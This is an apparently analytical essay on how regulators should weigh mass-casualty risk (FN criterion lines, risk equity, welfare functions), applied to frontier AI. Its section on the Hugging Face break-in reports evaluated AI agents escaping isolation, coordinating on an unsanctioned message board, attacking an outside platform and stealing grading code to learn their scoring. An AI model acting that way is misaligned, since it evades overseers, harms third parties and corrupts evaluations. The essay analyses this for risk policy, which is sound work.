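The weakest premise in the Pareto argument is that people care only about their own survival. Schelling's family wanted to share a plane because they cared about what would happen to any who outlived the others. Linnerooth-Buyer shows that cost-benefit analysis also gives every expected death the same weight only if the people exposed care about nothing but their own chance of survival and nobody else would pay to protect them.

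If the inhabitants want their city to outlive them, they may all prefer scattered deaths to a small chance of losing everyone. The Pareto principle would then require the regulator to respect that preference. Harsanyi's theorem would still hold, but each person's utility would depend on what happened to the others, so total utility would no longer fall by the same amount with every death. The theorem therefore supports neutrality about wellbeing, but neutrality about deaths only if people's concern for others doesn't depend on whether the deaths happen together.

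This is a real concession, but concern for others can also make deaths that occur together less bad than separate ones. Richard Zeckhauser reasoned in 1976, as Linnerooth-Buyer notes, that people might pay less in total to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent the same number of separate deaths, because families who die together leave fewer people to grieve. Suppose each separate death leaves five mourners and each mourner's grief is a twentieth as bad as a death. A separate death then counts as 1.25 deaths, while a death in a disaster that leaves no mourners counts as one. Surveys don't establish the case for a penalty either, since Rheinberger and Treich find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. A neutral regulator can add grief to the estimate like any other side effect, whichever way the evidence points.

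### Disasters without a ceiling

Neutrality permits a small enough risk of any disaster, however large. Suppose medicines designed by AI would save 9,000 lives a year, but the models behind them had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The models would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year, so someone who compared only expected lives would go ahead. Many people would refuse, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong. A limit on individual risk might not stop the project, because HSE regards a risk of about 1 in a million as the edge of what is broadly acceptable.

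Raising the exponent doesn't create a ceiling either. A line of slope 2 still allows a disaster of any size at a low enough frequency, and if a regulator weighs risks against benefits, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. A regulator who wants a ceiling has to add one as a separate rule.

Neutrality also does not determine how much total risk to allow. If the regulator caps expected deaths at 0.01 a year, the level implied by HSE's benchmark, the yearly probability of an event that kills 8 billion people can be at most 1 in 800 billion. The medicine project would exceed that cap by a factor of 800,000, and the regulator would forbid it whatever its benefits.

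Equal weighting by itself makes large disasters count for a great deal, because 1,000 deaths weigh 1,000 times as much as one. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that an engineered virus kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. A risk-neutral government that values each life at $8 million should be willing to spend up to $8 billion a year to remove that risk.

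## The fairness case for accepting the risk of many dying together

A regulator who counts only expected deaths doesn't care who bears the risk. A million people who each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death count the same as 100 people who are certain to die. Most people would consider the even split fairer, and decision analysts call this evenness "risk equity". In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that a regulator who scores outcomes only by the number of deaths and prefers to even out people's risks must also prefer a wider spread of death tolls. Fairness therefore seems to favor catastrophe acceptance, which is the opposite of what a steep criterion line implies.

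### Keeney's theorem for two people

Suppose a factory could expose each of its two neighbours to an independent 0.1 risk of death, or expose one to a 0.2 risk and the other to none. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way. With the even split, the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the chance that exactly one dies is 0.18, and the chance that neither dies is 0.81. With the uneven split, these chances are 0, 0.20 and 0.80.

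With D(N) again standing for the badness of N deaths, the regulator prefers the even split only if

$$0.18\,D(1) + 0.01\,D(2) < 0.20\,D(1), \quad \text{so} \quad D(2) < 2\,D(1)$$

Two deaths together must therefore be less than twice as bad as one. With an exponent of 2, the even split scores 0.22 and the uneven split 0.20, so a regulator who penalises large accidents this way would put the whole risk on one neighbour.

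The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If the two risks are m + d and m − d, the chance that both people die is m² − d², which grows as the gap between the risks narrows. The same is true for any two people in a larger group, as long as everyone's risks are independent.

Larger groups make the conflict look worse. Suppose a hazard will kill one of 100 people on average. If each person runs an independent 1 in 100 risk, there is a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths, but there is no such chance if one named person is certain to die and the rest are safe. With an exponent of 2, the shared risk scores 1.99 and the certain death scores 1, so the certain death ranks as the better option, which few regulators would want to defend in public.

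They rarely have to, because the conflict almost vanishes when individual risks are small. If a million people each run an independent 1 in a million risk, the score with an exponent of 2 is 1.999999. Doubling the risk for half of them and removing it for the rest lowers the score only to 1.999998. A regulator with even a slight separate preference for fairness would spread the risk equally.

Keeney's theorem doesn't allow for a separate preference, because the score depends only on the number of deaths. Keeney and Robert Winkler dropped that restriction in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which combines the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the resulting deaths in one model. A regulator can try to minimize deaths, distribute risk equitably and avoid catastrophes, but has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.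 Rheinberger and Treich quote a conclusion by Lichtenstein and colleagues that a society can achieve only one of these three goals, but this overstates the conflict between them.

### When people's risks are linked

Independence is a poor assumption for most catastrophes, since a flood or an epidemic threatens many people at once. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, work out what happens without that assumption.

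| Risks | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for one neighbour, none for the other | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 each, never die together | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 each, independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 each, always die together | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the neighbours can never die together, the even split has exactly the same death tolls as the uneven one, so it is fairer without being more catastrophic. The even split is far more catastrophic if they always die together.

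For two people, Bernard and colleagues prove that evening out the risks makes the death toll more catastrophic exactly when the resulting correlation between their deaths exceeds a critical level. That level is never higher than the original correlation, so fairness and avoiding catastrophe still conflict whenever evening out the risks leaves the correlation unchanged or raises it. The conflict disappears if the correlation falls far enough. Suppose one person has a 1 in 2 risk of dying and another has an independent 1 in 4 risk, which gives a 1 in 8 chance that both die. A policy that gives each a 3 in 8 risk but ensures they never die together is both fairer and less catastrophic.

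No such simple rule exists for larger groups. In one of their examples, a policy evens out the risks faced by two of three people, and every pair of risks is uncorrelated both before and after the change. The policy raises the variance of the death toll from 5/8 to 6/8 but lowers the chance that all three die from 1 in 8 to zero.

For the AI disasters that people fear most, everyone's risk depends on the same event. An engineered virus that spreads worldwide threatens people in every country, and a disaster that kills everyone gives each person exactly the same risk. That leaves no uneven risk to correct, so Keeney's theorem gives a regulator no reason to be lenient about such a disaster.

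The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a worldwide disaster to a local one. Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing everyone in its host country, which has 10 million people. If two countries of that size drew lots to host it, every inhabitant of both would face a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk before the draw. A second project with a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of killing everyone in both countries would spread the risk just as evenly and have the same 10,000 expected deaths a year, but it could kill 20 million people. Someone who wants only equal chances has no reason to prefer the second project.

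Some technologies force a choice between spreading risk more equally and avoiding many deaths at once. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which narrows the gap in risk between good and bad drivers, but a software bug could crash every car on the same day. AI could have a similar effect on medicine. If every hospital used the same model, patients in poor districts might get diagnoses as good as those in rich ones, but an undetected flaw would affect all patients at once.

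### Diamond's coin

Keeney's kind of fairness concerns people's chances before the outcome is known. Another kind concerns the outcome itself and gives a more direct argument for catastrophe acceptance. A 1967 example from the economist Peter Diamond helps separate them. In a version with deaths, a coin toss decides what happens to Ann and Bob.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
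| Random victim | Bob dies | Ann dies |
| Fixed victim | Bob dies | Bob dies |

Each option has one expected death. Diamond argued that a random victim is fairer than a fixed one because it gives both people a chance. Ann and Bob each have a 1 in 2 risk of death under both the random victim and the shared fate, in which either both die or neither does, so how someone ranks these two options tests their attitude to catastrophe.

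Economists rank such options with social welfare functions, which combine everyone's wellbeing into one score. In the formulas below, p is the probability of outcome s, and u is person i's wellbeing in that outcome, here 1 for life and 0 for death. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's expected wellbeing:

$$W_U=\sum_i\sum_s p_s u_{is}$$

Prioritarian functions give extra weight to people who are badly off by applying a concave function φ, such as the square root. The ex ante version applies it to each person's expected wellbeing, and the ex post version to their wellbeing in each outcome:

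$$W_{EA}=\sum_i \varphi\Big(\sum_s p_s u_{is}\Big), \qquad W_{EP}=\sum_s p_s\sum_i \varphi(u_{is})$$

Fleurbaey instead asks, for each outcome, what level of wellbeing would be just as good if all n people had it. His function averages those levels by probability:

$$W_F=\sum_s p_s\,\varphi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi(u_{is})\Big)$$

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a function that multiplies across people. It is catastrophe-averse if the constant ε is positive and catastrophe-accepting if ε is negative:

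$$W_{BZ}=\sum_s p_s\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(1-\prod_i(1-\varepsilon u_{is})\Big)$$

The table uses the square root for φ. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Welfare function | Shared fate | Random victim | Fixed victim | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | All equal |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | Fixed victim worst |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | All equal |
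| Fleurbaey's | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Shared fate best |
| Bommier and Zuber's, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Shared fate worst |
| Bommier and Zuber's, ε = −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | Shared fate best |

The ex ante prioritarian row is a good reason to doubt that fairness requires catastrophe acceptance. The function in that row favours even risks, as Diamond wanted, but is neutral between the shared-fate and random-victim cases. It does both because it depends on each person's risk rather than the number of deaths.

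Fleurbaey objects to ex ante prioritarianism with a case about climate change. In one scenario the far north and south gain and the tropics lose, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, wellbeing ends up much worse distributed than before. The result is certain to be bad, but if everyone's expected wellbeing stays the same, the change counts as harmless under ex ante prioritarianism. Fleurbaey also doubts that Diamond's example refutes functions that rank the random and fixed victims equally, because if having had a fair chance matters to Ann and Bob, the numbers for their wellbeing should include it.

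Adler and colleagues prove that none of the functions they examine favours both spreading risk evenly (risk equity) and penalizing large accidents (catastrophe aversion). This holds even if the planner transforms the utilitarian or ex post prioritarian total to make it more averse to catastrophe. Bernard and colleagues suggest that policymakers may have to score the two goals separately.

### How much is a shared fate worth?

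Fleurbaey's function ranks the shared fate first because the first death creates inequality. When both people live, the score is 1. One death lowers it to 0.25 and a second lowers it to 0, so the second death reduces the score by a third as much as the first.

The weakness of this argument shows when the coin lands tails. Ann then dies under both options, but Bob dies only under the shared fate. His death makes the two of them equal but does nothing for Ann. Fleurbaey's function counts Bob's survival as a gain, but a smaller one because Ann is dead.

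Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, suggests that whether to accept a risk of many people being harmed together depends on what they stand to lose. He compares contaminated foods that either make everyone ill at once or make a few people ill at a time. If the worst outcome is death, a policy analyst may care most about avoiding a catastrophe. If it is ruinous medical bills, the analyst may care more about the inequality between those who have to pay them and those who don't. This distinction is sensible because a person in debt has to live among richer neighbours, whereas someone who has died gains nothing from other people's deaths.

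Even someone who accepts Fleurbaey's function in full should draw an almost neutral criterion line for most disasters. With the square root and a population of n, the badness of N deaths is

$$D(N)=1-\Big(1-\frac{N}{n}\Big)^2$$

In a world of 8 billion people, each death in a disaster that kills 8 million counts for only 0.05 percent less than a death in a small accident. The discount stays small unless a disaster kills a large share of humanity, and it reaches one half at extinction. A planner using this function would therefore accept an almost 2 in a million chance of extinction to avoid 8,000 certain deaths, even though that chance means nearly 16,000 expected deaths. A function with more aversion to inequality would accept an even higher chance.

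The catastrophe-averse version of Bommier and Zuber's function has the opposite problem unless the planner adjusts ε to the size of the population. If ε is 0.01 in a city of a million, the deaths of 999,000 people would lower the score by less than 0.01 percent, because the thousand survivors account for almost all of the score.

### The cost of looking at everyone together

The functions of Fleurbaey and of Bommier and Zuber are sensitive to catastrophe because they are non-separable, so a planner can't assess each person's prospects separately and add them up. The planner's decision can then depend on the fate of people it doesn't affect.

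Suppose Ann can keep a wellbeing of 2 for certain or take a gamble that gives her 4.4 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble raises her expected wellbeing to 2.2, and Bob's wellbeing stays the same whatever she does. If Bob's wellbeing is 2, Fleurbaey's function with the square root scores the safe option at 2 and the gamble at 1.79, so a planner using it would stop her. If Bob's wellbeing is 0, the scores are 0.5 and 0.55, so the planner would let her go ahead.

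The dead are the clearest case of people whom today's risks can't affect. A planner who took them into account might have to know how well the ancient Romans lived before deciding whether to license a chemical plant. Fleurbaey considers leaving past generations out, but then the verdict on a policy can depend on when the planner makes it, which he regards as a deep failure of rationality.

He also proves that two conditions together rule out any aversion to inequality. The first is that a planner never prefers an option that is certain to turn out worse. The second is that the planner always respects a group's preference when its members all run the same risk and nobody else is affected. A planner who meets both must rank options by a weighted sum of expected wellbeing, as in Harsanyi's theorem. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that, within Fleurbaey's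 class of functions, a planner who wants to ignore the wellbeing of the dead can use either a utilitarian function or a special multiplicative one. The multiplicative function still allows aversion to inequality but limits how far people's wellbeing may range.

A steep penalty on deaths can be non-separable too. If a government squared the total number of deaths from all accidents in a year, an explosion that killed 100 people at a chemical plant would add 10,000 to the score in a year with no other deaths, but 210,000 in a year with 1,000 road deaths. The chemical regulator would therefore need to forecast road deaths to assess the plant's risk. Criterion lines avoid this by treating each accident separately, but the regulator then has to decide what counts as one accident.

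### From a family to a nation

The most persuasive case for a shared fate is Schelling's example of four relatives who can fly together or separately when one of four planes is defective. Flying together is better under Fleurbaey's function even if nobody grieves, because the shared flight scores 0.75 and the separate flights score 0.56.

Schelling's own reason was bereavement, which applies poorly to a whole nation. Suppose everyone has five close relatives and an epidemic kills 1 percent of a country at random. Each victim leaves 4.95 mourners on average, almost as many as someone who dies alone. Even an epidemic that killed half the country would leave 2.5 mourners per victim. Bereavement decreases mainly when whole families die together, which can happen in a house fire as well as in a national disaster. Bereavement is therefore a reason to care about who dies with whom, but not to be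 lenient about high death tolls.

Four relatives can also agree to board the same plane, but millions of people can't all agree to share a risk, and many would refuse because they want their children or their country to outlive them. Society can also carry on if the family dies. Fleurbaey suspects that people want to avoid catastrophes mainly because a disaster in one generation could prevent the next from existing. He sets this worry aside by assuming that his fixed population already includes every relevant future person. An AI regulator can't set it aside, because a disaster that killed everyone alive would also prevent all later generations from existing.

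### Who gains and who bears the risk

The arguments so far concern fairness among people exposed to a risk. But Keeney (1980) notes in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* that a small group often bears the risk of a large project, such as a power plant, while another group receives the benefits. His theorem leaves out this problem by assuming that everyone benefits equally.

Frontier AI could impose the same risk on everyone but benefit people very unequally. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people at random. Everyone then runs the same 1 in a billion yearly risk of dying from it. If a billion people benefit from the model, the other 7 billion bear seven-eighths of the expected deaths and get nothing in return. A farmer who has never used a computer runs the same risk as the company's owners, who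 collect the profits.

A risk concentrated on a few people can be fairer than one spread evenly. Bovens compares base-jumping with urban cycling, which kills the same number of people from a much larger group. He thinks it reasonable to spend money on the cyclists' safety first, because the jumpers chose their high risk. By the same reasoning, a danger that fell only on an AI company's staff and shareholders would be less objectionable than an equal number of expected deaths spread across the world.

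For AI, fairness between those who gain and those who bear the risk matters more than spreading the risk evenly, because worldwide disasters already expose people fairly evenly. This kind of fairness supports giving outsiders a say in the risk limit, requiring companies to carry insurance, and sharing the benefits more widely. It doesn't support accepting the risk of many dying together, since people who get nothing from a model have no reason to prefer dying together to dying separately.

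This kind of fairness could even justify a slope above 1 in some industries. A small accident at a chemical plant may kill only workers, who are paid to be there, while a large one kills mostly neighbours. HSE's limit on individual risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. If a regulator gave neighbours' deaths ten times the weight, and the victims changed from all workers at five deaths to nearly all neighbours at 5,000, the slope would be about 1.33 over that range and 1 beyond it. An AI-enabled attack would probably kill mostly outsiders whether it killed 50 people or 5 million, so for AI this kind of fairness supports a lower criterion line but not a steeper one.

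## The case against limits based on the number of deaths

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to criterion lines of any slope. They argue that regulators who use such a line ignore most of what they know about a hazard and contradict themselves. They propose a limit on average harm instead. The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reject every formula based only on the death toll, which also rules out Evans and Verlander's proposal.

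### One point on the curve

To check a hazard against a criterion line, a regulator only has to find the death toll at which its FN curve is highest relative to the line. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a formula for that ratio, which in the notation used for criterion lines above is

$$v=\max_N \frac{F(N)\,N^{\alpha}}{C}$$

The hazard passes if v is at most 1. If v is 1.2, accidents of some size are 20 percent more frequent than the limit allows. A regulator who picks the option with the lowest v is following a minimax rule, which means minimizing a maximum. The result depends on only one point on the curve, which could be at three deaths or 3,000 and need not be the deadliest accident.

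Suppose the limit is 0.01/N a year. One plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills exactly 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 a year. A second plant's FN curve lies exactly on the line from one death to 1,000.

| Measure | Plant with one kind of accident | Plant along the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point relative to the line (v) | 1.2, so it fails | 1, so it passes |
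| Expected deaths a year | 0.012 | about 0.075 |
| Yearly frequency of any fatal accident | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly frequency of more than 100 deaths | None | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Score with an exponent of 2 | 1.2 | about 20 |

The regulator would reject the first plant and approve the second, which has six times as many expected deaths. Aversion to large accidents can't explain this, because only the second plant could kill more than 100 people, and weighting each accident by the square of its death toll makes that plant look even worse by comparison. To agree with the ranking the line produces, someone would have to think that nearly all the harm in an accident comes from the 84th to the 100th death, the only range where the first plant's curve is higher.

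Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft thesis on Dutch safety policy, shows how the same flaw affects decisions about a single plant. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100, and a regulator who weights each accident by the square of its death toll finds this just tolerable. The operator then eliminates the larger accident. This halves the plant's weighted risk, so the smaller accident could become twice as likely, 1 in 50, and the regulator should still accept the plant. But a criterion line that passes through the original curve allows an increase only to 1.01 in 100. Jongejan concludes that the same line would remain appropriate only if 100 deaths were no worse than 10.

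### Two bad plants can make a good one

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious problem. They think a pair of hazards should be tolerable if each hazard is tolerable, and intolerable if each is intolerable. The limit for the pair should be the sum of the two separate limits.

Evans and Høj describe two systems that are each allowed to cause accidents with N or more deaths 1/N times a year. One kills 10 people once every 10 years on average, and the other kills 100 people once a century, so each is exactly at its limit. Together they cause accidents with 10 or more deaths 0.11 times a year. The combined limit is 0.2, so v is 0.55 and nearly half of the combined allowance is unused.

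If both frequencies were 50% higher, each system would fail the criterion on its own, with a v of 1.5, but the pair would still pass, with a v of about 0.83. An owner of two intolerable plants could therefore have them judged tolerable by asking the regulator to assess them together, without making either plant safer.

Regulators often apply the same limit to every site regardless of its size, which gives operators an incentive to split large sites. Jongejan notes that a Dutch operator could divide a large plant into smaller legal entities, each with its own allowance. The Dutch limit on individual risk used to prevent this, because workers at one half of the divided plant counted as neighbours of the other half, and one half would almost certainly have had to close. The government dropped that provision in 2004. An AI regulator that set a limit for each model would face the same problem,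 since a developer could replace one general system with five specialized ones.

The choice of unit matters for routes too. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods applied to each kilometre of a route. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On the first, every kilometre just meets the limit. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the rest have little risk. The limit allows only the first route, even though the second has a lower total risk.

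Replacing the line with a limit on average harm wouldn't solve this part of the problem. If every legal entity could cause up to 0.01 expected deaths a year, splitting a plant into two entities would still double its allowance. Jongejan proposes setting a national limit and dividing it among the hazards, ideally according to how much it costs to reduce the risk from each. Because those costs are hard to estimate, he suggests using the quantity of dangerous material as a rough substitute. The AI equivalent would be a limit for the whole industry, and someone would have to decide each company's share.

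### A limit on expected disutility

Evans and Verlander's alternative uses the whole curve. If f(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people, the regulator gives each accident a badness of N to the power alpha, multiplies by its frequency, adds up the results and sets a maximum T:

$$\sum_N f(N)\,N^{\alpha}\le T$$

With an exponent of 1, the rule limits expected deaths. A maximum of 0.05, for example, would reverse the verdicts on both plants. The rule also passes the merger test, because the score for two hazards combined is the sum of their separate scores. If each hazard exceeds its limit, the two together must exceed the sum of those limits.

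The rule doesn't settle the dispute about mass casualties, because a regulator still has to choose the exponent. But it does separate that choice from the accidental effects of a curve's shape.

Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, finds that the usual score can give extra weight to disasters but is still risk-neutral and does not reflect uncertainty about how frequent accidents are. Suppose a country has 1,000 identical plants, and engineers know that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident per year. The country can expect 25 accidents in 50 years. Suppose instead that the engineers think it equally likely that the chance is 1 in 1,000 or practically zero. The country will then have either about 50 accidents or almost none. The average is still 25, so the score is the same, whatever exponent it uses.

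An official might well prefer the first situation, but an exponent applied to each accident's death toll can't represent that preference. Bedford therefore uses two parameters, one for aversion to disasters and one for aversion to risk, and points out that earlier writers had confused the two.

Evans and Verlander estimate the probability that an accident kills exactly N people by dividing the frequency of such accidents by the frequency of all fatal accidents. Rheinberger and Treich report that Bedford considers this a mistake for rare accidents with very high death tolls, and hard to defend for something like a climate catastrophe.

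Nobody knows the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. Rarity alone would not be a problem, because the frequency of a rare event is almost the same as its probability, as Jongejan's derivation shows. If accidents happen at random with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of exactly one in a given year is 0.00009999. But the score depends heavily on the frequency assumed for the largest disasters. With an exponent of 2, a 1 in a billion yearly chance of a million deaths adds 1,000 to the score, which is 50 times the total for the plant that lies along the whole line. An assessor who put the chance at 1 in 100 billion would add only 10. For AI, the score would mostly reflect the assessor's guess about the largest disaster, though a test against a steep criterion line would depend on the same guess.

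### Lines as a rough screen

Jongejan accepts that criterion lines are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, but defends them as practical tools for roughly balancing risks against other interests. This defense seems fair if the regulator uses a line to decide which hazards need a closer look, rather than which ones to permit.

In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues (2010) used the worst point on the FN curve in this way to compare Dutch areas enclosed by flood defences. They estimated a curve for each area, found the line of slope 2 that just touched it, and ranked the areas by the height of their lines. The riskiest areas were in the densely populated south-west, where coastal floods leave little time to evacuate. With a slope of 1, the same eight areas ranked highest, in a slightly different order.

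The ranking does depend on one's attitude to large disasters. Zuid-Holland, where a flood would kill nearly 1,600 people on average, ranks second of the eight areas with a slope of 2, but seventh when ranked by flood probability multiplied by average death toll. The choice of areas to study first would be the same either way.

The minimax problem had little effect here because the researchers had assumed that every FN curve had the same exponential shape. Under that assumption, a curve's highest point relative to a line of slope 1 rises in proportion to expected deaths, so both measures give the same ranking. Real curves vary more, but the possible error is limited if the line is neutral. A hazard that stays within C/N can cause at most about 7.5 times C expected deaths a year if it can kill no more than 1,000 people, and about 23 times C if it can kill all 8 billion people alive. A regulator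 worried that the test would pass hazards with too many expected deaths could make the line 23 times lower.

That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about AI, where estimates of a disaster's probability can easily differ by a factor of 1,000. The minimax argument is a good reason not to treat a criterion line as a precise definition of tolerable risk, but for a first screening of AI systems it matters much less than the quality of the estimates.

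### What an accident reveals

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff find insufficient justification for using "any function of N fatalities" to model an accident's effect on society. An accident that does little direct harm can still have immense consequences if it leads people to expect more frequent or more serious accidents.

The case against these limits draws on several empirical studies, including a survey of students that gave little support to extra weight for large accidents. Slovic described the wider pattern in *Science* in 1987. When people rated how strongly various accidents would signal that similar or worse ones might follow, the ratings were highest for technologies they dreaded and thought poorly understood. A train wreck can kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people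 know roughly how trains go wrong, while a small accident in a genetics laboratory might alarm a whole country. The accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors elsewhere and more use of expensive fuels.

This evidence shows that two accidents with the same death toll can have very different effects, so the death toll alone is a poor predictor of those effects. It doesn't show that the number of deaths is unimportant. Two train wrecks probably send similar signals, but one that kills 200 people is still worse than one that kills 20. The ratings also measure what people believe an accident reveals, and those beliefs may be wrong.

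Slovic and colleagues propose abandoning functions of the death toll and instead modelling in detail the events likely to follow an accident. For a chemical explosion, the model might include evacuations, closures of similar plants and the cost of replacing their output.

*F-N Criterion lines*, a presentation by the engineering consultant Høj, similarly recommends estimating an accident's indirect consequences directly. Høj makes a strong case by working out what steep slopes imply in money. He values one life at 7 million Swiss francs. If a regulator squares the death toll, an accident that kills 1,000 people has an implied extra cost of nearly 7 trillion francs, on top of 7 billion for the deaths themselves. With an exponent of 3, the extra cost is about 7,000 trillion francs, while the world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion.

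Detailed models are harder to check, though. An inspector can compare an FN curve with a limit line in minutes, whereas a model of how an accident might affect politics and markets contains dozens of guesses that a company's lawyers could dispute. The regulator would also still have to decide how large a combined total of closures, lost trust and deaths is acceptable, and whether very large totals deserve extra weight.

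### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, five agents built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

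No deaths were reported in the break-in, so it would score zero under any exponent and wouldn't appear on an FN curve, which starts at one death. An agency that assigned investigators according to casualties would not have investigated it. Yet OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

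So far, this is what Slovic and colleagues would predict. People cared about the break-in because it suggested that isolation can fail and that hundreds of agents can work together without permission. It is weaker evidence of whether agents would try to hurt anyone, because these agents seemed to be trying mainly to improve their marks.

But the break-in is weaker evidence against limits on deaths than it first appears, because such limits apply to estimates of future risk, and a harmless event can change those estimates. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a regulator was 90 percent confident that agents under test would escape about once a century, and thought there was a 10 percent chance they would escape about once a year. After an escape that year, the regulator should be about 88 percent confident in the higher rate. The regulator's estimate of the frequency of escapes should therefore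 rise eightfold, from about 0.11 a year to 0.88.

If the share of escapes that lead to mass deaths stays the same, the estimated frequency of mass deaths also rises eightfold. The whole FN curve moves up, and a developer that was well within its limit may now exceed it. The regulator doesn't need to change the slope or equate the break-in with some number of deaths.

This only works if developers update their risk assessments after such events. A developer that estimates risk only once, before release, will miss the signal whatever limit it uses. The best practical lesson from the signal argument is therefore to require a new assessment after escapes, thefts and near misses, even when nobody was hurt.

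### Paying for fear

A regulator could go further and set a stricter limit for frightening accidents, even when their estimated death toll is no higher. The argument for this is that fear has real effects. Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* attributes extra road deaths after the attacks of September 2001 to Americans avoiding flying.

A forecast of an attack's consequences should include road deaths among people who drive because the attack made them afraid to fly, but it can count these like other indirect deaths, without a separate penalty for fear. A government may also be able to prevent some of them cheaply by telling people how dangerous driving is compared with flying, roughly as Gigerenzer recommends.

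If a risk estimate already includes the revised probability of future accidents and the deaths caused by public reaction, adding a penalty for "signal value" would count much of the same harm twice. It would also make safety limits depend on publicity. Suppose two AI systems are each expected to cause 10 deaths a year, one through an engineered virus and the other through thousands of separate errors in medical advice. If newspapers cover only the virus, a limit based on alarm would become stricter for the first system and do nothing for the patients harmed by the second. The limit might then loosen when newspapers lose interest, even though the virus would be just as dangerous.

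Public concern can still reflect something the risk estimate leaves out. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff considers the complaint that quantified risk assessment can't capture "societal concern" and agrees that current forms of such assessment are inadequate. People angry about the Hugging Face break-in may object that OpenAI exposed an outside company to an experiment it hadn't agreed to join. That objection would be legitimate even if everyone agreed that the risk of death was tiny. The remedy is rules on consent and liability, since lowering the permitted frequency of mass deaths would do little for Hugging Face.

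Counting public alarm against developers would also give them a reason to hide incidents. If a developer's limit tightened whenever one of its incidents made the news, the easiest way to stay within the limit would be to disclose fewer incidents. Revising the probability after each incident also creates some incentive to hide them, because developers that disclose incidents get higher risk estimates than those that don't. Regulators who want to learn from harmless failures therefore need to require reporting and punish concealment more heavily than the failure itself.

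## Whether it is rational to be risk-averse about lives

Bedford's two parameters separate a dislike of disasters from a dislike of risk. A dislike of risk could justify a penalty on mass casualties even if deaths are no worse when they happen together. A regulator might agree that each of 1,000 deaths in an explosion is as bad as a death at a road junction, but still refuse to stake 1,000 lives on one gamble. Harsanyi's theorem can't show that this refusal is a mistake, because it assumes that the planner ranks options by expected utility, which is the point in dispute.

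### Two ways to be risk-averse

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a planner ranks hazards by their expected disutility:

$$\text{expected disutility}=\sum_i p_i\,D(N_i)$$

Within this theory, a planner is risk-averse about lives if D rises faster than the death toll, as when D(N) is N squared. The formula is the same whether the planner believes that deaths get worse in large numbers or, as might also be the case, is only reluctant to gamble.

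The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different theory, risk-weighted expected utility, which she defends against two critics in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The planner lists the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and starts from the worst. The planner then adds each step up to a better outcome, after shrinking it by a risk function r:

$$\text{REU}=u_1+\sum_{j=2}^{n} r(P_j)\,(u_j-u_{j-1})$$

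Here P_j is the probability of an outcome at least as good as u_j. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², Buchak's usual example, possible improvements get less weight than their probability, so bad outcomes get extra weight. Utility can be minus the number of deaths, which makes every death equally bad.

With p², the number of risk-weighted deaths is the expected value of the higher death toll in two independent runs of the future. If a hazard has a 50 percent chance of causing 400 deaths, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two runs has 400 deaths, so the hazard counts as 300 deaths. The table applies both theories to Sunstein's three environmental problems.

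| Problem | Expected deaths | Score with squared disutility | Risk-weighted deaths, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |
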